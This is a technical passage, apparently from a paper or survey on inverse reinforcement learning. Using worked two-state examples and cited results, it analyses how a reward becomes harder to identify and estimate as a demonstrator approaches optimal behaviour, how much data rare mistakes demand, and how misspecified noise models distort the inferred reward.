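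| Difference d | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.0067 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.9933 | 1 − 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 1 − 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 − 7.2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 1 |

The five probabilities all differ at every positive temperature, but the last three are equal at α = 0. The invariance partition groups reward differences together only if they produce exactly the same probability. Differences of 0.5 and 1.5 are therefore in separate groups at α = 0.01, even though their probabilities differ by only 2 × 10⁻²², and in the same group at α = 0.

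The row for d = 0.01 shows that the curves approach the step more slowly when the difference is small. At α = 0.1, the demonstrator chooses almost as if the two actions were tied, and even at α = 0.01 it takes the worse action 27% of the time. A difference equal to α produces this 73:27 split at every positive temperature, so no positive temperature brings the demonstrator close to its limit for every reward at once.

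The same is true of larger problems. The groups of indistinguishable rewards are the shaping classes at every α > 0, but at α = 0 they are coarser, and each contains all the rewards with the same best actions. The two-state example has nine of these coarser groups.

### Three limits in the two-state example

The example's true reward is the point (d₁, d₂) = (0.5, 1.5) in the plane of signed value gaps. An observer's inferences as the temperature falls depend on what else stays fixed. The calculations below use the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

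Suppose first that the reward is fixed and the observer knows the exact policy and the temperature α. At every positive temperature, multiplying the log-odds by α gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the only compatible point is (0.5, 1.5). At α = 0 the log-odds are infinite, so the observer would have to multiply zero by infinity, which has no definite value.

The same holds for the MCE demonstrator. Its soft gaps change with temperature, but the soft Bellman equations correct for this.

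Now suppose that the observer knows each mistake probability only to within some tolerance δ, as happens with any finite record. With δ = 0.01, these are the value gaps that remain compatible with the demonstrator's behaviour:

| Temperature α | Compatible d₁ (true value 0.5) | Compatible d₂ (true value 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 1.40 to 1.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 to 0.53 | above 0.91 |
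| 0.1 | above 0.41 | above 0.46 |
| 0.01 | above 0.046 | above 0.046 |
| 0.001 | above 0.0046 | above 0.0046 |

At a temperature of α = 0.5, the compatible points fill a small rectangle around the true one. When α falls to about 0.33, the mistake rate in state 2 drops below δ. A rate of zero is then within the tolerance, so the gap in that state could be arbitrarily large and the rectangle has no upper edge. The gap in state 1 loses its upper bound in the same way at about α = 0.11.

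From then on, the observer has only lower bounds. A mistake probability is at most δ exactly when

d ≥ α log((1−δ)/δ)

Once the true mistake rate is negligible compared with δ, this is the only condition left. For δ = 0.01 the right-hand side is 4.6α, which goes to zero with α. Every point in the quadrant of positive gaps therefore becomes compatible as α falls, even one as lopsided as (0.001, 1000), which becomes compatible at a temperature of about 0.0002. With a smaller tolerance, the same thing happens at a lower temperature. If δ is one in a million, for instance, the bound is 13.8α, which also goes to zero.

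Finally, suppose that the policy stays fixed while the observer assumes lower and lower temperatures. Take the policy with mistake probabilities of 0.27 and 0.047, whose log-odds are 1 and 3. An observer who assumes a temperature of α infers the point (α, 3α), which is the true point when α = 0.5 and (0.05, 0.15) when α = 0.05. As α goes to zero, the inferred point moves along a straight line to the origin. The same thing happens in Cao and colleagues' formula for the MCE demonstrator, where the term α log π(a|s) vanishes, leaving only a shaped version of the zero reward.

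At zero temperature, the origin is the correct answer for this policy, because an optimal demonstrator takes both actions in both states only if the actions tie in each state. This leaves only the shaped versions of the zero reward, so the inferred class converges to the whole feasible set and there is no jump. A jump can occur only if the policy's probability of some action goes to zero. If the true reward made the actions tie in state 1 but not in state 2, the limiting policy would still determine that the gap in state 1 is exactly zero, but it would no longer determine the size of the gap in state 2.

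### The order of the limits matters

The exact observer and the observer with a tolerance reach different answers, and the difference remains as the tolerance shrinks. The compatible set is the single point (0.5, 1.5) if δ goes to zero before α, but the whole quadrant if α goes to zero before δ, so the limits do not commute.

What an almost optimal demonstrator reveals to an almost perfectly informed observer therefore depends on how small the demonstrator's randomness is compared with the observer's error.

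The reward can be partly identifiable if the temperature α and the tolerance δ go to zero together. Suppose δ = exp(−c/α) for some fixed c. The probability of a mistake with gap Δ is roughly exp(−Δ/α), which is far larger than δ if Δ is below c and far smaller if Δ is above c. In the limit, the observer learns every gap below c exactly, but learns only that the larger gaps are at least c.

With c = 2, both gaps in the example are below c, and the compatible set shrinks to the true point. With c = 0.25, both gaps are above c, and the set becomes a quadrant with its corner at (0.25, 0.25). With c = 1, the observer learns that d₁ is 0.5 and that d₂ is at least 1, so the set is a half-line. If α is 0.05 in this last case, the tolerance is 2 × 10⁻⁹. The observer can accurately measure the mistake rate in state 1, which is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, but can't tell the rate in state 2, which is 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, from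 zero.

### The feasible set collects the limits along every path

Inference takes a temperature and a policy and returns a set of rewards. At a positive temperature, it returns a shaping class if the policy gives every action a positive probability. At zero temperature, it returns the feasible set. Continuity has more than one definition for maps that return sets, and this inverse map satisfies one of them at zero temperature but not another.

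The inverse map has a closed graph, meaning that if sequences of temperatures, policies and matching rewards all converge, the limiting reward matches the limiting policy at the limiting temperature. For the case where α goes to zero, suppose some action has a positive gap under the limiting reward. Gaps depend continuously on the reward, so the action's gap eventually stays above some fixed positive number along the sequence. The bound on mistakes then forces the action's probability to zero. The limiting policy therefore uses only actions with a gap of zero, which is the definition of optimal.

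This depends on allowing unused actions to tie with the ones the demonstrator takes, as Ng and Russell's conditions do. Suppose both gaps in the example equal √α. The mistake probability is then about exp(−1/√α), so the policy approaches the deterministic one as α goes to zero. But the gaps also go to zero, so all actions tie under the limiting reward. That reward is in the feasible set, but not in the group that Skalse and colleagues assign to the deterministic policy.

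Every feasible reward is also the limit of some such sequence. If a reward makes all unused actions strictly worse, we can keep it fixed and lower the temperature. If it leaves some unused action tied, we can add √α to the reward for the demonstrator's own action in each state. This raises the gap of every unused action by √α, which is enough for the policy to converge to the right limit, and the added term vanishes as α goes to zero. The feasible set of a deterministic policy is therefore exactly the set of reward limits along all paths that lead to that policy at zero temperature.

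The inverse map is not inner semicontinuous at zero temperature. If it were, then for every reward in the limiting policy's feasible set and every path of policies approaching that limit, we could choose rewards from the feasible sets along the path that converge to that reward. The path generated by the true reward is a counterexample. The policy approaches "go from state 1, stay in state 2", whose feasible set includes rewards with signed gaps of (1, 1). But at every positive temperature on this path, all rewards in the inferred class have gaps of (0.5, 1.5), so they cannot converge to a reward with gaps of (1, 1).

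Along some paths, the inferred reward does not converge. If the mistake probability in both states falls like exp(−1/α²) as α goes to zero, the inferred gaps are about 1/α and grow without limit, even though the policy converges to the same deterministic policy.

On this account, a shaping class never turns into a feasible set. In the example, each class is a two-dimensional plane at every positive temperature, and a sequence of identical planes does not become a four-dimensional region. So the common claim that the reward becomes less identifiable as the demonstrator gets closer to optimal is false in the strict sense of "identifiable".

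The classes merge at zero temperature without growing beforehand, because the policies that distinguish them become identical only there. As the temperature falls toward zero, these policies get closer together. For the classes at (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), the largest difference between their mistake probabilities is 0.15 at α = 0.5, 0.0066 at α = 0.1 and 0.000045 at α = 0.05. An observer with zero tolerance can tell the two classes apart at every positive temperature, but an observer with any fixed positive tolerance can no longer do so once the temperature is low enough.

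### The reward is in the rates

The information that disappears at zero is about how fast the probabilities of the inferior actions vanish. The band for the soft values gives a lower bound on each probability as well as an upper one. Together they show that, for the MCE demonstrator,

−Δ(s,a) − α log|A|/(1−γ) ≤ α log π(a|s) ≤ −Δ(s,a) + αγ log|A|/(1−γ)

Both margins go to zero with α, so

α log π(a|s) → −Δ(s,a)

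The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has the same limit. In state 1 of the example, where the gap is 0.5, its value of α log π for the worse action is −0.66 at α = 0.5, −0.5007 at α = 0.1 and −0.500002 at α = 0.05. Putting the limit into the reward formula of Cao and colleagues gives the recipe for the feasible set, with the true gap in place of an arbitrary non-negative number. A sequence of policies whose temperature falls to zero therefore determines the gaps, but the optimal policy it converges to does not.

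Müller and Cayci prove similar two-sided bounds, with a slightly larger error, by tracking how the MCE policy changes as the temperature α falls. They show that as 1/α increases, the logarithm of each action's probability changes at a rate equal to the action's advantage. The advantage is how much more reward the demonstrator would earn by taking that action now and then following its current policy than by following the policy from the start. It is negative for a bad action, and it approaches minus the value gap as the policy becomes optimal.

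In the example, when α falls from 0.1 to 0.05, 1/α rises from 10 to 20, and the logarithm of the mistake probability falls by about 5 in state 1 and by 15 in state 2. That is 0.5 and 1.5 per unit of 1/α, which are the value gaps in the two states. At α = 0 both probabilities are zero, so the policy no longer shows that one fell three times as fast as the other on a logarithmic scale.

Most of this information is also missing from any single measure of how far the policy is from its limit. Müller and Cayci use a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state. This measure, too, shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ_min/α), so an observer can learn only the smallest positive gap from its rate. At α = 0.05, mistakes in state 1 are about 500 million times as likely as mistakes in state 2, so state 1 accounts for almost all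 of the distance. To recover the gap of 1.5, an observer has to measure the probability of a mistake in state 2 separately.

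## Why nearly deterministic behaviour makes the reward hard to estimate

A real observer has only a finite record of the states the demonstrator visited and the actions it took there. At a low temperature, the observer can estimate how much better one action is than another only from how often the demonstrator chooses the worse one. These mistakes are rare, so the length of the record needed grows exponentially with the inverse of the temperature.

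Most calculations below concern one state with two actions whose values differ by Δ. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, they apply separately to each state of a larger problem, where n is the number of visits to that state. For the MCE demonstrator, they apply to the soft gaps.

### From a probability to a gap

Let p be the probability of the worse action. The log-odds formula gives the gap as

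Δ = α log((1−p)/p)

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to p is −α/(p(1−p)). A small error ε in p therefore moves the inferred gap by about αε/(p(1−p)). When p is small, this is close to

αε/p ≈ αε · exp(Δ/α)

The factor α shrinks as the temperature falls, but the exponential grows much faster. In state 1 of the two-state example, the gap is 0.5. If the observer's estimate of p is off by 0.00001, the inferred gap is off by 0.000025 at α = 0.5, by 0.00015 at α = 0.1 and by 0.011 at α = 0.05. At α = 0.025, p is 2 × 10⁻⁹, far smaller than the error, so the approximation breaks down and the inferred gap has no upper bound.

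The error in the gap is also α times the relative error in p, ε/p. An observer who knows p to within 10% therefore knows the gap to within about 0.1α, however small p is. But counting gives poor relative accuracy for rare events, which makes the gap hard to estimate when p is small. In n visits, the demonstrator makes about np mistakes, and this count typically varies by about √(np). The relative error in p is then about 1/√(np), so the error in the gap is about α/√(np).

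A hundred mistakes thus determine the gap to within about 0.1α. At a lower temperature, the same number of mistakes would give a more precise estimate, but the observer would have to wait exponentially longer to see them.

### How many visits a gap takes

Fisher information measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. In large samples, the standard error of a good estimate is one over the square root of the total information.

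To calculate it, we need to know how the logarithm of each action's probability changes with Δ. For the worse action the rate of change is −(1−p)/α, and for the better action it is p/α. The information from one visit is the average of the squares:

p · (1−p)²/α² + (1−p) · p²/α² = p(1−p)/α²

After n visits, the standard error of the gap is α/√(n p(1−p)), which agrees with the estimate above when p is small. Setting the standard error to 10% of the gap and solving for n gives

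n = 100 (α/Δ)² / (p(1−p))

This depends only on the ratio Δ/α. The table also shows the average number of mistakes the demonstrator makes in that many visits, and the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of at least one mistake.

| Δ/α | Mistake probability | Visits for a 10% standard error | Expected mistakes in those visits | Visits for a 95% chance of one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 40,000 | 19,000 | 5 |
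| 1 | 0.27 | 510 | 140 | 10 |
| 2.4 | 0.083 | 230 | 19 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 600 | 4 | 450 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 | 1 | 66,000 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 120 million | 0.25 | 1.5 billion |

The number of visits needed is smallest when the gap is about 2.4 times the temperature. The demonstrator then makes a mistake about once in twelve visits, and 230 visits are enough.

Estimation is also hard at high temperatures, for a different reason. When Δ/α is 0.1, the demonstrator takes the worse action 47.5% of the time, only 2.5 percentage points less than if the actions tied. Measuring that difference to within a tenth of its size takes 40,000 visits. Doubling the temperature here roughly quadruples the number of visits, whereas halving it from Δ/α = 10 to Δ/α = 20 multiplies the number in the third column by about 5,500.

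The best temperature for estimating a gap depends on the gap's size, so no single temperature is best for every state. In the two-state example, the gap of 0.5 is easiest to estimate at α = 0.21 and the gap of 1.5 at α = 0.63. The best compromise is about α = 0.38, where estimating each gap takes about 350 visits to its state. If the two gaps differed by a factor of 100 instead of three, no temperature would reduce the visits needed to below about 35,000 for both states.

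### Actions the demonstrator never takes

The formula for the standard error becomes unreliable towards the bottom of the table. It is accurate only when the number of mistakes has a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which requires a fair number of mistakes. At Δ/α = 10, the formula gives 22,000 as the required number of visits, in which the demonstrator makes one mistake on average. There is a 37% chance that it makes none, and the log-odds estimate is then infinite. At Δ/α = 20, the chance of no mistakes in the required 120 million visits is 78%.

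The formula requires so few mistakes because the error it allows is large. For a gap of 20α, a 10% error is 2α, which means the estimate of p can be wrong by a factor of about seven. Even a single mistake would usually determine p that well. For large gaps, seeing a mistake at all is harder than reaching this precision, so the last column is the better guide. It gives a larger number of visits than the third column once Δ/α exceeds about 5.8.

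If the demonstrator makes no mistakes in n visits, the observer can still rule out small gaps. A mistake probability of 3/n would produce at least one mistake with 95% probability, so the observer can conclude with that confidence that p is below 3/n. This puts a lower bound on the gap:

Δ ≥ α log(n/3), approximately

This is the lower bound from the previous section with 3/n as the tolerance. Ten times as many visits raise it by only 2.3α. At α = 0.1, the lower bound on the gap is 0.58 after a thousand visits without a mistake and 1.27 after a million.

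Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting these models, chooses the reward under which the observed behaviour is most probable. A record of n visits with no mistakes has probability (1−p)ⁿ, which keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. Statisticians call this problem separation. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that logistic regression has finite maximum-likelihood estimates only if the groups it tries to distinguish overlap in the data, and here the mistakes provide that overlap.

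The same thing happens in sequential problems. If a candidate reward makes every observed action the only best one in its state, multiplying that reward by ever larger numbers brings the probability of every observed action ever closer to 1. This is true of every such reward, so the estimates are infinite. If the rewards r(s,a) are unrestricted, even one unseen action in a visited state has an infinite estimated gap. A problem with 100 states and four actions has 300 gaps between best and inferior actions, and all 300 inferior actions have to appear in the record for every estimated gap to be finite.

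Software avoids infinite estimates by penalising large rewards or capping them. When working with frequencies, a common method is to add half an observation to each count. The estimated gap after n visits without a mistake is then α log(2n+1), or 0.76 for a thousand visits at α = 0.1. This estimate depends on the number of visits and the choice to add half an observation, not on the true gap.

### The jump becomes a crossover

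In n visits, the demonstrator makes about n · exp(−Δ/α) mistakes. This number is one when

Δ = α log n

A gap that is 3α below this value produces about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate the gap to within about 0.2α. A gap that is 3α above it produces 0.05 mistakes on average, and the observer will almost certainly get only a lower bound. The transition from measured gaps to lower bounds therefore takes place over a range of a few α around α log n. These are the crossover points for several temperatures and record lengths:

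| Temperature α | 1,000 visits | 1 million visits | 1 billion visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

In finite data, the jump at zero temperature appears as a crossover point that rises without limit along each row and falls towards zero down each column.

In the two-state example at α = 0.1, with a thousand visits to each state, the crossover is at 0.69, between the two gaps. The demonstrator makes about seven mistakes in state 1, from which the observer estimates the gap there as 0.5, with a standard error of 0.04. In state 2 it almost certainly makes none, so the observer learns only that the gap is at least 0.58. The estimate for state 1 and the bound for state 2 are so close that the observer would not know which mistake is worse, although the true gaps differ by a factor of three.

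### States reached only by mistakes

The visit counts so far are based on the assumption that the demonstrator reaches the state often enough. At low temperatures, the demonstrator rarely reaches some states because it enters them only by mistake.

Suppose the demonstrator in the example starts in state 2, where its best action is to stay. It reaches state 1 only by making the mistake with gap 1.5. At α = 0.5, it spends about 6% of its steps in state 1, so the 510 visits needed to estimate the gap of 0.5 there take about 8,300 steps. At α = 0.1, it spends about 3 in every 10 million steps there, so although the estimate needs only 600 visits, they take about two billion steps.

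In general, if the easiest route to a state involves mistakes with gaps Δ₁, Δ₂, …, the demonstrator visits that state with a frequency of roughly exp(−(Δ₁+Δ₂+…)/α). The frequency of a mistake in that state is this value multiplied by exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the mistake's own gap. The exponents add, so to estimate a gap of 0.5 in state 1, the observer must see an event with a probability of about exp(−2/0.1), or two in a billion.

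The noisy demonstrators still reach every reachable state eventually, but this puts no limit on how long the observer must wait.

An observer that doesn't know the transition probabilities must also estimate them. Cao and colleagues do this by counting where the demonstrator ends up after each action in each state. At α = 0.1, the demonstrator goes from state 2 only about once in three million visits, so the observer just as rarely sees where that action leads.

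Randomness in the environment can help by taking the demonstrator to states it would otherwise rarely reach. If chance moved it from state 2 to state 1 once in every 100 steps, the demonstrator would make 600 visits to state 1 in about 60,000 steps, however low the temperature. However, its mistakes in state 1 would remain as rare as before.

### A guarantee for log-probabilities

Several recent papers give guarantees for finite data. Whether the exponential appears in their results depends largely on how each paper measures error.

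Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error in the logarithm of each action's probability, which is the quantity the reward formula needs. They assume n independent choices in a given state and a known lower limit m on the action's probability. At a chosen confidence level c, the estimated log-probability is then within

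ε/(m − ε), where ε = √( log(2/(1−c)) / (2n) )

of the true one. The bound holds only when ε is smaller than m, which requires n to be at least of order 1/m². Since m can be no larger than the probability p of the rare action, the required number of visits grows like exp(2Δ/α), the square of the growth in the table above.

At Δ/α = 5, with 95% confidence and m equal to p, the bound starts to apply at about 41,000 visits and guarantees an error of at most 10% of the gap after about 370,000. The Fisher information suggests that about 2,300 visits would give similar accuracy and confidence. The difference comes from the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in a frequency. The inequality allows for the same chance variation whether an action is rare or common, although the frequency of a rare action varies much less. The bound is valid, but it overstates the number of visits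 needed at low temperatures.

In practice the lower limit m is usually unknown, and Shehab and colleagues replace it with the estimated probability. For an action that never appears, this estimate is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the method still requires every action to appear in the data at least once.

They also tested how much data reward recovery takes in a small simulation. The demonstrator moved around a five-by-five grid for 50 steps, with five available actions, and its reward changed at five random times. An algorithm looked for the smallest number of changes that could explain the behaviour, and the researchers repeated the test with ten random reward functions. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes every time. With estimated policies it found the following numbers on average:

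| Trajectories | Changes found (true number 5) |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 3.5 |
| 4 million | 4.8 |
| 8 million | 5.0 |

Rare actions probably had little to do with this. The temperature was 1, the rewards started between 0 and 1, and each change added at most 0.4 to any of them, so the demonstrator must have been fairly random. The experiment is closer to the top of the visits table, where the observer has to measure small differences between common actions. The observer also had to measure them separately for each of 25 states and 50 time steps. 200,000 trajectories give each combination of state and time step 8,000 visits on average. For an action with probability 0.2, the error bound at the experiment's confidence level is then about 0.14, large enough to hide many of the changes. With eight million trajectories, the bound is about 0.02.

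### Errors weighted by the demonstrator's own behaviour

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who watches one long run of N steps. The observer first fits a policy by maximum likelihood. From the shaping class of rewards consistent with that policy, the observer then chooses the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it. This choice fixes the arbitrary function of states that shaping leaves free.

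The guarantee rests on two main assumptions. The demonstrator's long-run behaviour must soon become independent of where it started, and every candidate policy must give every action at least some minimum probability, which rules out infinite estimates. If no two actions in a state differ in value by more than Γ, the true policy meets the second condition, with a minimum of about exp(−Γ/α) when there are two actions. The observer needs to know Γ, or some other limit on these differences, to choose a suitable minimum.

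The resulting bound on the squared error contains only the logarithm of this minimum probability, which is about Γ/α in size. Putting that into the bound, with everything else fixed, shows that it grows roughly like 1/α as the temperature falls, not exponentially. For rewards that vary smoothly over a continuous space of states, Belomestny and colleagues even obtain an error rate that improves as α falls, and they prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors in N. (Both results require N to be sufficiently large.)

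This is compatible with the exponential sample sizes above, because the error, like the reward, is weighted by how often the demonstrator takes each action. An action taken once in three million visits therefore has a weight of one in three million. In a problem with a single state and two actions, where the demonstrator takes the worse action with probability p, the chosen reward is pΔ for the better action and −(1−p)Δ for the worse one. Its weighted root-mean-square size is Δ√(p(1−p)), which is 0.0008 for a gap of 1.5 and α = 0.1. An observer who estimated both rewards as zero would miss the gap completely but have an error of only 0.0008 on this measure.

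The first assumption can also reintroduce the exponential. Suppose staying is the best action in both states of a two-state problem. The demonstrator then changes state only by mistake, so it takes about exp(Δ/α) steps for its current state to become nearly independent of its starting state. The number of steps that Belomestny and colleagues require grows in proportion to this time.

### A small error in a norm that collapses

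In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) obtain a bound that also seems to favour low temperatures. They consider n independent fixed-length trajectories from an MCE demonstrator and model the reward as a weighted sum of d known features. Their estimator chooses the weights under which the demonstrator's average return falls least short of the best achievable return, with entropy included. If the model is correct and the environment is deterministic, the squared error in the weights is of order αd/n, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no estimator can improve on this order.

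At a fixed number of trajectories, αd/n goes to zero with the temperature. But the error is not an ordinary distance between weights. It is a distance in the Hessian norm, which multiplies the error in each direction by the curvature of the estimator's objective in that direction. An appendix to the paper derives the curvature matrix, here in terms of α:

H = α × (Fisher information) = (1/α) Σ E[A Aᵀ], summing over time steps

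A is a list with one entry per feature. Each entry is that feature's expected future total after the chosen action, minus the average of that total over the actions the demonstrator might have chosen.

For one choice between two actions, we can use a single feature that is 1 for the better action and 0 for the worse. Its weight is then the gap Δ. The average value of the feature is 1−p, so A is p when the demonstrator takes the better action and −(1−p) when it takes the worse one. The average of A² is p(1−p), and therefore

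H = p(1−p)/α

This is α times the Fisher information calculated earlier, as it should be. The squared error in the Hessian norm is H times the squared error in the gap. Setting this equal to α/n gives

(error in the gap)² ≈ α²/(n p(1−p)) ≈ (α²/n) · exp(Δ/α)

which is the square of the earlier standard error. The exponential was hidden in H. For a gap of 1.5, both the curvature and the visit-weighted size of the reward in Belomestny and colleagues' measure collapse as the temperature falls:

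| Temperature α | Curvature H | Visit-weighted size of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.05 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The theorem also requires a minimum sample size, which depends on the smallest curvature in any direction. In the two-action case, this minimum is of order 1/(p(1−p)), or about exp(Δ/α), apart from a factor for the confidence level. The number of visits needed to see one mistake grows at the same rate, so the guarantee starts to apply at about the time the rare action starts to appear.

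Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require only that the curvature be positive in every direction, whereas earlier work required the demonstrator to visit every state with some minimum frequency. But a state the demonstrator seldom reaches adds little curvature, so rare states also raise the minimum sample size.

The directions with zero curvature are provably the same for every choice of weights. Changing the weights can make a positive curvature extremely small but never zero, which agrees with the earlier result that the invariance partition is the same at every positive temperature.

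Random transitions increase the error of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's estimator, which matches the average feature totals in the demonstrator's trajectories. These totals vary with both the demonstrator's choices and the random transitions. At a low temperature the choices hardly vary, but the transitions still do, and the error they cause is divided by the same tiny curvature. Maximum likelihood should avoid this extra error because it uses the probability of each choice given the state. However, its objective can have several local minima when transitions are random, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical method achieves the best possible accuracy in that case.

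Copying the demonstrator's behaviour is much easier than recovering its reward. The same theorem bounds the difference between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the learned policy's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound comes from dividing the squared Hessian-norm error by α, which leaves d/n. Once the sample is large enough for the theorem to apply, the accuracy of the imitation doesn't depend on the temperature. An observer who has never seen the demonstrator make a mistake can still imitate it well by always taking its usual action.

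## How small errors in the noise model distort the inferred reward

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the exact formula that turns value gaps into choice probabilities, but real demonstrators don't follow any formula exactly. When mistakes are common, a slightly wrong formula gives slightly wrong gaps. When mistakes are rare, the observer has to infer each gap from the far tail of an assumed noise distribution, and two distributions that assign similar probabilities to common mistakes can assign very different probabilities to rare ones. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink with more data.

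### A few random choices

Suppose a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational except that 0.2% of the time its attention lapses and it picks one of its two actions at random. Half of these random picks land on the worse action, so the demonstrator takes that action at least 0.1% of the time, however bad it is. An observer who applies the log-odds formula without knowing about the lapses can never infer a reward gap above α log(0.999/0.001), or about 6.9α.

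| True gap | Mistake probability without lapses | Mistake probability with lapses | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1α | 0.269 | 0.269 | 1.00α |
| 3α | 0.047 | 0.048 | 2.98α |
| 5α | 0.0067 | 0.0077 | 4.86α |
| 10α | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00105 | 6.86α |
| 20α | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00100 | 6.91α |

The wrong estimate also looks reliable. If the true gap is 20α, the demonstrator makes about a thousand mistakes in a million visits, and the observer infers a gap of 6.91α with a standard error of 0.03α. Without the lapses, the observer would almost certainly have seen no mistakes and concluded, correctly, that the gap was at least 12.7α.

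In the two-state example, the true gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. At α = 0.5 the lapses barely matter, and the observer infers 0.499 and 1.49. At α = 0.1 the inferred gaps are 0.49 and 0.69, and at α = 0.05 they are 0.343 and 0.345, so the two mistakes look almost equally bad. At still lower temperatures both inferred gaps are close to 6.9α, so they shrink toward zero even as the demonstrator pursues its reward more reliably.

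An observer who knows the lapse rate can subtract 0.1 percentage points from the observed frequency. But a gap of 10α adds less than 0.005 percentage points to that, so a 5% error in the assumed lapse rate is enough to hide the gap. Even with the exact rate, measuring this gap to within 10% takes about 500,000 visits, compared with 22,000 without lapses.

### Logistic and normal noise

With two actions, Boltzmann noise is the same as adding a random number from a logistic distribution to the difference between their values. A normal distribution would be an equally natural choice. It is also a symmetric bell curve, but its tails are much thinner.

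Suppose the demonstrator takes the worse action with probability 0.1 in one state and one in a million in another. Under logistic noise, the second gap is 6.3 times the first. Under normal noise, it is 3.7 times the first. The table gives the gap that each distribution implies, as a multiple of the gap at a probability of 0.1:

| Mistake probability | Logistic noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
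| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.4 | 4.7 |

As the mistake probability p shrinks, the reward gap inferred under logistic noise grows like log(1/p), while the gap inferred under normal noise grows only like the square root of log(1/p). In the two-state example, the true ratio of the gaps is 3. An observer who assumes normal noise for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator infers a ratio of 2.7 at α = 0.5, 2.0 at α = 0.1 and 1.9 at α = 0.05. As α goes to zero, the inferred ratio approaches the square root of 3, about 1.7.

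Proving that the reward is identifiable does not rule out this distortion. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (2024) points out that its condition for identifying a model's parameters does not involve the noise distribution, as long as the noise is independent of the utilities and has a density that is positive everywhere. An observer who assumes logistic noise and one who assumes normal noise can therefore each prove that the reward is identifiable. If each state has its own unrestricted gap, both also fit the observed policy perfectly but infer different rewards.

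Errors in extreme probabilities also spread to predictions about other choices. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study models in which the probability of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. In these models, the probabilities of preferring i to k and k to j determine the probability of preferring i to j. They prove that, for any smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing noise curve, the probability of preferring i to j can be arbitrarily sensitive to the probability of preferring i to k as the latter approaches 0 or 1. In their example, the probability of preferring k to j is 0.02, and two fitted models put the probability of preferring i to k at 0.9999 and 0.9801. Under logistic noise, the models then put the probability of preferring i to j at 0.995 and 0.50.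 (The paper prints 0.96 for the first figure, but its formula gives 0.995.) Under normal noise, the first figure would be 0.95.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Orsini et al. (2021) as evidence that human data differ detectably from data synthesised from the standard models of human behaviour. This does not establish how often people make very rare mistakes. To check a predicted mistake rate of one in a million, a researcher would have to watch people make the same choice several million times.

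### A distance between rewards

To measure how much a wrong noise model distorts the inferred reward, we need a distance between the true reward and the inferred one. The ordinary distance between their entries is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

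Skalse and Abate use a distance from *STARC* (2023). It replaces each reward with the member of its shaping class that has the lowest sum of squares, scales the result to length 1 and takes half the Euclidean distance between the two. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. In the plane of value gaps, two rewards are at distance 0 if they lie on the same ray from the origin. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. This regret is the most true reward an agent could lose by switching to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high.

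By this measure, the random lapses in the two-state example put the inferred reward 0.001 from the true one at α = 0.5, 0.21 at α = 0.1 and 0.31 at α = 0.05. The error at α = 0.05 is enough to reverse the ranking of some policies. For example, under the true reward, a policy that always stays is better than one that leaves state 1 and tosses a coin in state 2, since they earn 0.5 and 0.9 less than the best policy, respectively, averaged over the two starting states. Under the reward inferred at α = 0.05, the shortfalls are 0.34 and 0.21, so the coin-tossing policy looks better.

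### No continuous model tolerates every small error

Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the noise model always leads to a small error in the reward. Suppose the observer assumes that the demonstrator turns rewards into policies by a rule f, but the demonstrator really uses a rule g. They call g a δ-perturbation of f if the two rules' policies differ by at most δ for every reward. The rule f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the observer always infers a reward within ε of the true one, whichever δ-perturbation the demonstrator uses. (The definition covers only rules g whose policies f could also produce, so that the observer can always find a reward that fits.)

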